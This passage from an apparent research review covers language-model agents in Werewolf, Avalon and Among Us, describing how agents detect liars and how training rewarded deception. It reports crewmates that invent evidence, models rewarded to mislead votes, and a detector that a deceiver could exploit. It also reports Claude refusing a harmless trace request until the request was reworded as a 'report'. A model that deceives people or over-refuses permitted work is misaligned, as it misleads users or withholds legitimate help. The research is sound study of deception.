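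The main experiment left out closed models, but the researchers ran a preliminary test on six of them: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Before the message, these models separated werewolves from villagers by 2.01 points, compared with 1.31 for the largest open models. When a werewolf made a direct accusation, the closed models became slightly less suspicious of the target (−0.13) and more suspicious of the accuser (+0.50).

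Closed models also did better when they had rated the accuser as neither clearly trustworthy nor clearly suspicious. An accusation from such a player raised their suspicion of the target by 0.35 if the accuser was a villager and 0.05 if a werewolf, compared with 0.71 and 0.53 for open models. The closed models must have used information from the message or the game that their earlier rating of the accuser did not reflect. But a werewolf they had already rated as trustworthy could still mislead them.

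Discounting distrusted accusers can mislead a listening agent. When a closed model distrusted an accuser who was really a villager, it became 0.46 points less suspicious of the target and 1.14 points more suspicious of the accuser. If werewolves can discredit the seer early, the seer's later accusations against them will help them.

The method may also have affected the size of these shifts. Each model saw its earlier ratings when it reported the change, which could have anchored it to them and made the shifts smaller. The researchers chose this design because a model asked to rate the players afresh might have reassessed the whole game and not just the message. They did not compare the two designs. The question could also have made the shifts larger, since asking how a message changed a belief suggests that it should have. But zero was the most common answer in every size group, at 33% to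 45% of responses.

The models were also reading finished games that other agents had played, so the results don't show how often a shift in suspicion would have changed a vote.

### Training a listener to look for motives

A listener can also ask what a speaker wants others to believe, and why. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, trained a small model to do this in five-player Avalon without Merlin or any other special role. One good player, the Investigator, speaks last in each round. Before speaking, it writes down several things about each of the other players:

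- the best explanation of the player's behaviour if they are good, and the best one if they are evil
- how suspicious the player is, on a five-level scale from minimal to extreme
- what the player believes
- how the player is trying to influence others, if suspicion is strong or extreme

In one example, a two-player mission fails. A good player accuses one of its members, who is evil and deflects. The Investigator strongly suspects the accused player and infers that this player expects the ambiguity to delay an accusation.

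Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 remarks from 250 games. Language models wrote nearly all of the remarks, using 37 assigned tactics that range from sharing evidence to outright lying. Some tactics mislead with true statements. In 25 games kept out of training, the best version of the trained model detected evil players better than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about as well as Claude Opus 5.5.

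Part of that advantage may come from how the researchers built the games. A program chose the votes using fixed rules. Under these rules, good players never reject a team in the first two rounds, while an evil player left off an all-good team rejects it 20% of the time. Any early "no" vote therefore proves that the voter is evil and that everyone on the proposed team is good. A model trained on these games could learn this pattern, but the others had no reason to expect it.

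Games between people don't have this flaw, so they are a better test. In 20 of them, every trained version had a higher F1 score than the original Qwen3-8B, so some of what the model learned in training carried over to real players.

The training examples may not do much for the biggest weakness in the Werewolf results, though, which is that liars misled larger models when the models trusted them. Those models already coped fairly well with accusers they distrusted, and the examples include analysis of how a player is trying to influence others only when suspicion of that player is already strong. Writing an innocent and a guilty explanation for every player should help somewhat, because it makes the listener consider that a trusted player might be lying.

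### When a player wants to look guilty

In a two-team game, a villager can often do well by voting for whoever seems most suspicious, without thinking about anyone's motives. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) makes this strategy fail by adding a Jester, who wins only if the group votes them out, in which case both the villagers and the werewolves lose. A suspicious player may then be a werewolf whom the village should eliminate or a Jester whom everyone else should keep in the game.

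A Jester has to make the villagers suspicious of it without letting the werewolves realise that it is the Jester, whereas a MultiMind agent tries to lower everyone's suspicion.

Mittal's game has six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. It has no seer, because a reliable source of information would remove much of the ambiguity. In each of Mittal's 60 games, one model (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 or Llama-3.3-70B) played every role. In half the games, the Jester could read lessons the model had written after earlier games. The table shows the results of each set of ten games, and how many ended with the werewolves helping to vote the Jester out on the first day.

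| Model | Lessons | Jester wins | Village wins | Werewolf wins | Werewolves helped eliminate the Jester on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The Jester won 33 of the 60 games, while the two werewolves won 5. The werewolves' votes are the clearest sign of poor reasoning about incentives. A werewolf knows who its partner is, so any other suspicious player must be the Jester or a member of the village team. Voting out the Jester loses the game at once. The prompts also warned players that someone who looked suspicious might be the Jester.

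Mittal also counts it as self-sabotage when werewolves kill the Jester at night, which happened in 12 games that the village went on to win. This is less clearly a mistake, because it uses up a kill but also removes a player who could have beaten the werewolves.

To check that the Jester was responsible, Mittal replaced it with another villager in 11 GPT-4.1 games. The village won all of them, compared with 35% of matching games with a Jester. GPT-4.1 could therefore look very good at finding werewolves in a two-team game, even though it did badly when the most suspicious player was not always the right target.

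Mittal also had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the transcripts and guess each player's role. It identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than a random choice among the four roles, but identified villagers 84% of the time. Mittal concludes that nothing in the transcripts distinguishes a Jester from a werewolf, and that the werewolves were following the same cue as everyone else.

But the werewolves already knew their partner, so they only had to tell the Jester from an innocent player. The other players' suspicion ratings would have helped, since Jesters and werewolves scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on average, while villagers and doctors scored between 0.22 and 0.51. The werewolves seem to have had enough evidence to be wary of the top suspect, but failed to consider what that player wanted.

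The lessons helped DeepSeek's Jester most. About 15% of its lessons distinguished between looking like a werewolf and looking like a villager, compared with 5% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's. One lesson was to vote against the consensus to look like a werewolf, but only after the main suspect was gone. Mittal takes this as a sign that deeper reasoning about other players made the lessons more useful. The evidence is thin because each set had only ten games. In a larger run of 62 games that reassigned roles to names each time, GPT-4.1's Jester also benefited, winning 93% of games with its lessons and 63% without them.

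These models are from 2024 and 2025. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had newer models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf. Patel describes evil teams carrying out elaborate joint schemes and good teams working together to expose them, but still saw limits in the models' long-term strategy.

### What memory of earlier games does to trust

Listeners who play together repeatedly can also judge a speaker by past games. To study this, Ellawela had the same five GPT-5.1 agents play 50 games of Avalon in a row, with new random roles each time. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes on their own play and on the other players. They could read these notes in later games.

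Roles are random, so Alice being good last game is not evidence that she is good now. Her record can only help others interpret her behaviour, for example if she talks differently when she is evil.

The agents' notes suggest that such differences exist. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. They called him "subtle" 12 times when he was good and 16 times when he was evil. If he was evil in the expected 20 of the 50 games, they used "subtle" twice as often per evil game as per good game. Taken at face value, subtle behaviour would raise his probability of being evil from 0.40 to 0.57. The same rule wouldn't work for Alice, because the notes about her included "subtle" slightly less often per game when she was evil.

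The agents already knew the roles when they wrote these notes, so they may have called the same behaviour "straightforward" in a good player and "subtle" in an evil one. Ellawela did not test whether the notes helped the agents recognise evil players in the next game.

Agents with better reputations were chosen for missions more often. Ellawela counted positive words in the notes from the first 20 games, then compared the two most praised agents, Alice and Diana, with the two least praised, Bob and Eve. Over the remaining games, Alice and Diana got 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve got. The gap was 38% when cases in which leaders chose themselves were excluded.

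This is only a correlation among four agents, whose names stayed the same throughout. In the third game, Bob said he preferred to start with Alice and Diana because both tended to play straightforwardly early on. He had seen only two games by then, so the preference may have come from chance or a habit of picking certain names, and then persisted because the agents kept praising the players they had chosen.

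The agents mentioned past games 105 times in their discussions, and some came to see that relying on those games was risky. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player was evil this time. Eve suggested trying a new pair for a fresh read.

A trusted player who draws an evil role should find it easier to get onto missions and sabotage them. Ellawela doesn't report how often this happened or whether well-regarded agents won more often when they were evil. Evil players tend to let early missions succeed, as Eve did twice in one game before sabotaging a later mission, but this tactic doesn't require a reputation from previous games.

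In another part of the study, evil won less often when agents had memory. Ellawela ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, split evenly across group sizes from five to ten players. Evil won 40 of the games with memory (67%) and 48 of those without (80%). The largest gap was with nine players, where evil won 5 of 10 games with memory and 9 of 10 without. The overall difference could be due to chance, but it is weak evidence against the idea that deceivers benefit more from remembered reputations. The agents also remembered lessons about their own play, so any gain for the good side might come from better tactics rather than from knowing whom to trust.

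## Training agents to persuade and to detect

Notes from earlier games help an agent only while they are in its prompt. Training changes the model's weights, so the agent reads and speaks differently in every later game. Researchers can reward the model for naming the deceivers, changing other players' minds or winning. Their choice affects whether it learns to detect deception, to practise it, or both.

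### Rewards for listening and speaking

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes agents trained to play a text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. The training started from RWKV, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used no examples of human play. After someone reports a body, each player speaks twice, using up to 20 tokens per message. Before the discussion and after every message, the program asks each living crewmate whom it would vote out and records the probability of each answer. These answers don't affect the game, but they show each crewmate's first-order beliefs, and the training uses them to teach both listening and speaking.

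For listening, the program knows who the impostor is and penalises each crewmate by

listening loss = −log p,

where p is the probability that the crewmate gives to the true impostor. For speaking, let B be the sum of p over all living crewmates. A crewmate who has just spoken receives

speaking reward = B after the message − B before it.

Suppose Red is the impostor, and Alice, Bob and Carol suspect Red with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, so B, their sum, is 1.1. Alice says she saw Red leaving the room where the body was. The probabilities rise to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, which makes B 1.6, so Alice's reward is the increase, 0.5. Bob's listening loss falls from 1.20 to 0.69.

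Alice gets the most reward when her messages change Bob's and Carol's minds, and which messages do that depends on what Bob and Carol already believe. But she never has to write down a second-order belief (a belief about what they believe), because training only makes messages like her successful ones more likely.

Most of the improvement came from the listening loss. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model identified the impostor 20% of the time, about as often as random guessing. After training on the listening loss alone, it identified the impostor 62% of the time. Even the smallest version of RWKV, with 169 million parameters, reached 60% after training, while an untrained version with 7 billion parameters reached 22%.

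Rewarding only wins and completed tasks taught the agents much less about who was lying. Even when Sarkar and colleagues started from the model already trained to listen, it soon lost the ability to identify impostors and voted for everyone with equal probability. The result of a game is weak evidence of whether any one vote was right. Adding the listening loss back raised the win rate a lot, and adding the speaking reward raised it slightly more. With both, the agents won twice as often as with neither, and more than three times as often as the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, which won less than 20% of its games.

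The speaking reward may have added so little because agents that had learned to listen were already sharing their suspicions. Teaching a model to interpret messages can therefore also change what it says, which makes it harder to train one skill without the other.

### Crewmates that invent evidence

The speaking reward depends on whether listeners move towards the truth, so a false message can earn it too. If Alice only guesses that Red is guilty and invents the sighting, she still earns 0.5. The trained crewmates did make up evidence to get enough votes to eject the right player. The listening loss doesn't discourage this either, because as long as crewmates mostly invent evidence against real impostors, listeners who believe them will make better predictions.

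A reward meant to help the majority find the deceiver did not prevent members of the majority from deceiving one another. Sarkar and colleagues consider this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game. They are unsure whether it comes from using small models with poor recall or would persist in larger ones.

To train impostors, the researchers kept the reward for winning and reversed the sign of the speaking reward. If an impostor's message lowers B from 1.6 to 1.2, the impostor earns 0.4. Crewmates and impostors then took turns training against each other's latest version.

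The impostors learned to accuse crewmates in the crewmates' own style. This sometimes worked, because crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support other players' claims. But in three separate runs with training on both sides, the crew's win rate settled at between 51% and 56% after a few rounds, much higher than with the untrained models. Some of that improvement came from crewmates learning to win by completing tasks, not from better discussion.

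When all the crewmates trained together, some early versions won nearly every game by using conventions that an impostor who knew them could easily defeat. In some runs, the crewmates stayed silent during discussions and voted out whoever spoke, which was always the impostor. In others, they all waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. Sarkar and colleagues fixed the problem by including one crewmate whose behaviour never changed, so the others could not rely on such conventions.

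### Training both sides in Werewolf

Other researchers have trained agents to play both sides of Werewolf, usually by rewarding wins rather than correct beliefs. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) left the language model unchanged and trained a small network to choose among its suggestions. Their game has two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers.

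The language model first guesses each player's role and rates their reliability from 1 to 10. It treats statements from players rated above 6 as potentially true and the rest as potentially deceptive. It then proposes several different actions or remarks, and the trained network picks one. The network learned by playing against earlier versions of itself and against agents with fixed styles of play.

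This separate network corrected habits that the language model could not correct by reasoning. When asked to play rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 correctly explained that it should choose at random, but then favoured rock. In Werewolf, the untrained agent similarly tended to kill Player 0 on the first night, which a doctor could exploit by protecting that player. The trained agent spread its kills almost evenly across players. When two players claimed to be the seer, untrained villagers abstained from voting 69% of the time, although at least one of the two had to be lying. Trained villagers abstained much less often.

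The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of the agent one after another. Each version played against the complete agent.

| Version | Win rate as village | Win rate as werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Without the trained network | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Also without multiple suggestions | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Also without role guesses | 0.16 | 0.54 |

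The trained network added 7 points for the village and 9 for the werewolves. Guessing roles added 6 points for the village and 7 for the werewolves. The gains are also similar for the two sides when measured in odds, so neither component clearly favoured one side.

The agent also performed about as well as a human player. When it took one seat among six human players, it won 36% of games as a villager and 67% as a werewolf, compared with 38% and 66% for a human in the same seat. The human players knew which player was the AI.

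In a later study, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, trained the language model itself, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The model plays both sides and proposes several remarks each time it speaks. A program groups remarks with similar meanings, so that thousands of sentences become a small set of moves, such as "claim to be the seer".
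2. An algorithm called counterfactual regret minimisation plays this simplified game against itself. It keeps a running total for each move of how much better that move would have done than the current strategy, and gradually shifts towards the moves that would have done better.
3. The researchers train the model to prefer remarks that match the resulting strategy. The improved model then produces new kinds of remarks for the next round.

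In the first round, werewolves sometimes revealed their role by accident. Later they stopped doing so, and instead pretended to be seers and invented results, or defended their partner while directing suspicion at other players. The same training taught the model, as a seer, to protect players it had checked without revealing how it knew, and to ask the village to vote together.

Training also improved detection, although no reward depended on role guesses. Playing against the final agent, the village correctly identified werewolves 59% of the time after one round and 72% after three. The werewolves' accuracy in identifying their main targets also rose, from 61% to 73% for the seer and from 49% to 67% for the doctor.

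The published results allow a four-cell comparison in which the "module" is two extra rounds of training. The figures are the village's win rates.

| | Werewolves after one round | Werewolves after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Village after one round** | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| **Village after three rounds** | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The top-left figure comes from a separate test of the one-round agent, which won 30% of games as the village and 70% as the werewolves. The paper doesn't name the opponent, but the agent was probably playing itself, because the two win rates add up to 100% and differ from its results against the final agent.

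The extra training raised the village's win rate by 16 points when only the village had it, and the werewolves' by 12 points when only they had it. When both sides had it, the village's win rate fell by 3 points. The standard error is about 6 points with 100 games per pairing, so giving both sides the extra training had no clear effect on the balance between them.

The final agent also did better than several agents that relied on prompts, winning 27% of games as the village and 73% as the werewolves. A version of ReCon adapted to Werewolf won 16% and 60%, almost the same as an agent prompted only to reason before acting.

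### Rewarding reading and influence separately

Training on wins leaves it unclear which skills improved. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* instead gives separate rewards for reading other players and for influencing them. It uses open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

Researchers trained models to detect hidden roles by rewarding correct predictions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 0.55 to 0.78 in Avalon and from 0.46 to 0.65 in Werewolf. In Werewolf, the improvement was largest late in the game. The model's F1 score for finding werewolves rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third, so it had learned to make better use of evidence as it accumulated.

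This training needs no rewards for lying, but the resulting skill can also help the evil side. When the researchers trained models to win Avalon in a single fixed role, only the Assassin improved steadily. Its success depends heavily on inferring which player is Merlin. The trained Assassin said less during the game, often just agreeing with others, and focused on the final guess.

The researchers also trained models directly to deceive. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins with the werewolf team. The researchers rewarded the model playing the Minion when other players voted for an innocent target it had chosen. Over training, the share of votes for that target rose by 28.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-7B but only 2.1 for Qwen3-4B. The werewolf team's win rate rose by 48 points with DeepSeek-7B and 4 points with Qwen3-4B.

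Influence can backfire when the speaker's beliefs are wrong, because a villager who persuades everyone to vote for the wrong person does more harm than one whom everyone ignores. In Werewolf tests that changed only the prompt, Qwen3-4B won 21% of games as the village. Adding a step for planning how to influence others lowered this to 12%, adding a step for guessing roles raised it to 30%, and adding both raised it to 34%.

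Finally, the researchers trained whole villages against fixed werewolf models, rewarding both reading and influence and penalizing the release of secret information. In nine-player Werewolf, the village's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The trained village then played 100 games against each of nine werewolf models, and its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B.

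Those win rates are far above the 51% to 56% that Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates achieved against impostors that kept adapting. The games differ, but the werewolves' lack of adaptation probably explains part of the gap. The villagers also shared the same weights and trained together, with no unchanging teammate to stop them from developing a private code, which could still work against new werewolves that had not learned it. The villagers' F1 scores for identifying roles were only 0.52 to 0.64, so they had no foolproof way to recognise one another, but they could have had a partial code.

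### Training only the investigator

Saad and colleagues excluded persuasion from training. Of the 5,000 remarks in their dataset, AVCORP, only the Investigator's 1,000 come with a reasoning trace, the written analysis described in the previous section.

The 37 tactics assigned to the other players form a grid. One axis describes how a remark relates to the truth: openly stating facts, framing them selectively, making claims without caring whether they are true, or saying something false. The other describes the speaker's social goal: cooperating, defending themselves, exploiting a situation, or sabotaging others. "Misframing", for example, means presenting accurate information in a misleading context.

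Only evil players use the tactics for exploiting and sabotaging, which account for 1,610 remarks. Of these, 906 involve framing and 515 use open statements of fact, such as a true detail that distracts from the main point. Only 122 state something false, so a detector trained on AVCORP has to learn to do more than spot contradictions.

GPT-5.4 wrote two versions of every trace, one using prompts adapted from ReCon, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better one. In 233 of 250 games, the chosen traces named both evil players and nobody else by the end. Someone who used only the mission results and guessed among the remaining possibilities would do so in about 81 games on average.

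Saad and colleagues attribute the difference to the dialogue. But the traces also drew on the votes, which sometimes reveal evil players. And when two traces passed every quality check, Claude, which had access to the true roles, picked the one closer to them. The traces are therefore better than GPT-5.4 would have produced without that help.

### From imitation to reinforcement

Saad and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the traces from 225 games. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and learned to favour those that scored above the group's average. One version produced only traces, and another also named the tactic each player was using.

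The first set of rewards encouraged the model to accuse too many players. One reward was for giving evil players a high suspicion rating, with no penalty for also suspecting good players. Another was the F1 score of the final accusation. Suppose the model is sure that Alice is evil and thinks Bob and Carol are equally likely to be her partner. If it names Alice and one of the others, its expected F1 score is 0.75. If it names all three, its score is 0.80, even though it is certain to accuse an innocent player.

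After training on these rewards, the trace-only version named an average of three suspects per round. The average fell to about two with a revised set of rewards, which compared each evil player with each good one and gave full marks only if the evil player had the higher suspicion rating.

The table shows how often each version named exactly the two evil players at the end of a game. It also gives an F1 score for guesses made throughout the games between people. The figures for trained trace-only versions are averages of three training runs.

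| Version of Qwen3-8B | Correct pair, 25 AVCORP games | Correct pair, 20 human games | F1 across all rounds, human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, trace prompt | 24% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Untrained, tactic prompt | 48% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Trace, first rewards: imitation | 36% | 47% | 0.58 |
| Trace, first rewards: with reinforcement | 33% | 30% | 0.57 |
| Trace, revised rewards: imitation | 39% | 40% | 0.56 |
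| Trace, revised rewards: with reinforcement | 64% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Tactic, first rewards: imitation | 52% | 35% | 0.53 |
| Tactic, first rewards: with reinforcement | 48% | 20% | 0.55 |
| Tactic, revised rewards: imitation | 48% | 45% | 0.54 |
| Tactic, revised rewards: with reinforcement | 72% | 35% | 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning helped on AVCORP only with the revised rewards. The best version named the correct pair in 18 of 25 games, the same number as Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. Claude initially refused in 16 games because Anthropic's system treated the request for a reasoning trace as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Claude answered after the researchers called the trace a "report".

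With 25 games, a lead of two could easily be luck. The researchers also trained the winning version only once, and it was the best of several versions. The trace-only version with the same rewards averaged 16 correct games over three runs, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The detector had no advantage in short games. In the ten that ended after three missions, it found the correct pair in seven, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each found it in nine. In the ten that lasted five missions, the detector found the pair in eight, while the four larger models found it in four to six. Longer games contain more votes and teams chosen by AVCORP's fixed rules, so knowing the dataset's patterns would help most in those games.

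### Transfer to games between people

The human games come from an existing collection in which six people played with the roles of Merlin, Percival, Morgana and the Assassin, none of which appear in AVCORP. After each mission, the detector guessed who was evil from the viewpoint of an ordinary good player, for a total of 82 rounds.

All eight trained versions in the table had higher F1 scores across these rounds than either untrained version. Much of this gain came from naming more suspects. With the trace prompt, the untrained model named 1.2 suspects per round, and 63% of them were evil. The best trained version named 2.1, and 58% were evil. Naming more suspects can raise F1 because the score also depends on how many evil players the detector misses. A detector that accused all five other players in every round would score 0.57, about the same as most of the trained versions.

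The training still seems to have taught the model something about human players. The best version named about one more suspect per round than the untrained model did, and roughly half of these extra suspects were evil, compared with about a third if they had been picked at random.

Training did not reliably improve the final verdicts. Trained versions named the correct pair in 20% to 47% of games, while the untrained model did so in 40% with one prompt and 20% with the other. After reinforcement learning, the verdicts were correct in an average of 6.6 games out of 20, compared with 8.5 after imitation alone.

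The prompt affected those results more than the training did. It explained how to weigh evidence and how many players to name. With a shorter prompt, the trained versions averaged only about 3 correct games, and some accused the player whose view they were supposed to take. By comparison, GRAIL detected deception by people without training its language model, because a separate tracker did most of the inference.

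A weakness in the training method may have contributed. During training, the model saw the high-quality traces from earlier rounds of the same game, but during testing it saw only its own. Copying the last high-quality accusation would have been right in 18 of the 25 AVCORP test games. The model may therefore have learned to rely on earlier conclusions, which would make an early mistake hard to correct.

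### Does this training also teach deception?

Saad and colleagues argue that a model does not learn to deceive from the traces, because all of them present the Investigator's side and none includes a plan to deceive. But they acknowledge that the remarks labelled with tactics show deceptive moves in context, and that a model could learn to imitate them.

The argument is sound for the detector as trained. The deceptive remarks appeared only in the prompt, and the imitation step trained the model only on its own output, the Investigator's analysis. None of the reinforcement rewards depended on persuading anyone, so the detector, unlike the crewmates in Among Us, had no incentive to invent evidence.

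A deceiver could still use the traces. When the Investigator strongly suspects a player, the trace describes what that player wants others to believe and why. A trained detector also predicts how suspicious a remark will seem. MultiMind used a listener model of this kind to search for the remarks that would draw the least suspicion. An evil agent could do the same with the AVCORP detector without further training.

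The remarks themselves pose a more direct risk. AVCORP records each one with the game situation, the assigned tactic, and the speaker's role and skill level, so someone could train a model to deceive by using that information as the prompt and the remark as the desired answer. Saad and colleagues say their list of tactics adds no new ability to deceive because it draws on published theories, but thousands of examples are more useful for training than a list. GPT-5.2 wrote most of the remarks on request, though, so anyone with access to a similar model could already produce more. The dataset would mainly help someone who wanted to teach deception to a small open model.

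Learning to analyse deception may also make a model better at deceiving, even if it never practises deceiving. Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates spoke more usefully once they had learned to listen, though they were also learning to win. For AVCORP, Saad and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B only as the Investigator. Researchers could have it play evil roles before and after its detection training and compare how often other players suspect it.

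## How unequal depth of reasoning decides who is fooled

A trained detector could help a liar because anyone who can predict a listener's reaction can choose a lie the listener will believe. A listener who expects this can interpret the lie differently, the liar can allow for that too, and so on. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one player stops reasoning a step earlier than the other.

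### Depth of mentalising

Alon and colleagues assign each player a depth of mentalising, the number of layers of other players' reasoning it can represent. A player at depth 0 or above assumes that its opponent is exactly one level shallower.

| Depth | How it models the other player | Example in Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Not at all: others' moves are just part of its surroundings | A werewolf who speaks without considering the listeners |
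| 0 | As depth −1 | A villager who treats every remark as an unguarded clue to the speaker's role |
| 1 | As depth 0, with beliefs it can change | A werewolf who chooses remarks to mislead such a villager |
| 2 | As depth 1 | A villager who asks why a werewolf would want to make that remark |

Second-order beliefs first appear at depth 1, because a depth-0 player doesn't think its opponent has any beliefs about it.

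A depth-0 villager cannot correctly model a depth-1 werewolf, because an accurate model would have to include the werewolf's model of the villager, which a depth-0 villager cannot represent. A villager who could represent it would be at depth 2. A player also cannot fully model an opponent of its own depth, because that model would have to contain a model of the player, which would contain another model of the opponent, and so on without end.

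Every player of finite depth meets some opponents it cannot represent. It explains their behaviour using the types of player it can represent, and a deeper opponent can work out in advance which explanation it will choose. This limit follows from the theory's assumption that each player has a fixed depth, which may not be true of people or language models.

### Updating beliefs about another player

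Alon and colleagues build their players with an interactive POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). An ordinary POMDP describes an agent that can't see the full state of the world. The agent gives each possible state a probability, updates these probabilities after every observation and chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward.

The interactive version adds the other player's mind to the unknown state. The agent has to estimate the other player's type, θ, which consists of a persona (what the player wants and privately knows) and the player's current beliefs. After seeing the other player make move a, it updates its own beliefs:

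new belief in θ ∝ Σ P(a | θ′, m) × P(θ | θ′, m) × old belief in θ′

Here m is the agent's own last move, and the sum covers every type θ′ that the other player might have been before. The first factor is how likely that type was to make move a. The second is how likely m was to change type θ′ into type θ by changing the other player's beliefs. The persona never changes. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

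A depth-0 agent doesn't need the second factor, because it doesn't model the other player as having beliefs that could change. Its update is then the same kind of calculation as finding evil pairs in Avalon, but with personas instead of roles.

### A bluff, step by step

Alon and colleagues simulate two games, one of which is small enough to work through by hand. In it, a row player chooses Top or Bottom while a column player chooses Left, Middle or Right. One of two payoff tables, chosen at random, applies for all 12 rounds. The numbers in each table are the row player's points, and the column player loses whatever the row player wins.

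| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Game 2, Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game 2, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player has a 50% chance of being told which game it is, while the column player is never told. Both see each other's moves after each round but don't see their points until the end.

Suppose the row player knows that it is playing Game 1. At depth −1, it assumes that the column player chooses at random, so it plays Top, which is worth 2 points on average, rather than Bottom, which is worth 2/3. A depth-0 column player soon infers that this is Game 1 and plays Middle, so neither player wins anything. Like Merlin, the row player reveals what it knows by acting on it.

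A depth-1 row player can predict this inference, so it plays Bottom, as an honest player would in Game 2. The next table uses the update rule above to show how the depth-0 column player's beliefs change. An uninformed row player sees no difference between the rows and chooses at random, while an informed one almost always picks the better row.

| Bottom moves seen | Row player is uninformed | Knows it is Game 1 | Knows it is Game 2 | Total chance of Game 2 |
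|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The row player begins the bluff by playing Bottom. This loses 2 points, where Top would have won 2, because the column player's best opening choice is Right. After two Bottom moves, however, the column player's best choice is Left, which would lose it no points in Game 2 but gives the row player 4 points in Game 1. In the simulations, the row player finished an average of 7 points ahead of the column player, out of a possible 8 per round.

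The column player updated its beliefs correctly across the types of row player it knew about, but none of those types was trying to influence them.

A depth-2 column player does know about that type, so it reads Bottom as a bluff, concludes that this is Game 1 and plays Right, winning 2 points a round. The row player is now the one fooled, because it assumes that the column player is at depth 0. It attributes the unexpected choices to random noise and keeps thinking that its bluff has worked.

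In this game, whichever player reasons one level deeper than the other wins, whether informed or uninformed, so relative depth decides who is fooled.

### When more depth doesn't help

A player can also reason too deeply for its opponent. Suppose an honest depth −1 row player plays Bottom against the depth-2 column player in Game 2. The column player mistakes this for a bluff, plays Right and loses 2 points. A depth-0 player would have believed the row player and lost nothing. *Between prudence and paranoia* reports a similar effect in a bargaining game, where agents with overly sophisticated theory of mind became paranoid and lost both trust and reward.

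A player makes this mistake because it assumes its opponent is exactly one level shallower. Alon and colleagues suggest that future versions could consider every shallower level, which would let a player recognise honest opponents as well as bluffers. But considering more possibilities probably makes learning slower. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, found that deeper players need more information, which prevents them from fully exploiting shallower ones in competitive games.

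Alon and colleagues also define deception so that the deceiver must reason more deeply than the victim. The other conditions are that the deceiver profits from the deception, makes a false type seem at least as likely as the true one, and causes the victim to choose worse. By this definition, a lie between two players who reason equally deeply doesn't count as deception, even if it works. Their result therefore shows how a deeper player can deceive a shallower one, but not that all deception requires greater depth.

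### Noticing behaviour that fits no model

A shallow player can defend itself without becoming deeper. It only has to notice that its opponent doesn't behave like any type it knows. Alon and colleagues add two checks for this, which they call the ℵ-mechanism (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph):

- **Typical behaviour.** The player compares its opponent's moves with those each known type would be expected to make. One version of the check compares how often each move appears. Another compresses the sequence of moves and compares the result with 200 simulated sequences, because a liar who keeps repeating the same move produces a sequence that compresses unusually well.
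- **Expected reward.** The player checks whether its total reward falls within the range it would expect against each type.

The player permanently rules out any type that fails either check. Once no types remain, it stops modeling its opponent and switches to a defensive policy. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this policy is minimax: choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad. In a game where both sides can gain, it is a grim trigger: refusing to cooperate for the rest of the game, even if this leaves the player worse off too. An opponent that reasons more deeply can predict this response, so the threat may deter it from cheating.

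In the row-and-column game, Alon and colleagues gave the checks to the depth-1 row player facing a depth-2 column player. The row player noticed that its opponent was not acting like a depth-0 player and switched to minimax. In Game 1, this meant playing Top, because its worst outcome is 0 and Bottom's is −2. The column player then did best by playing Middle, and the gap between the two players fell to zero.

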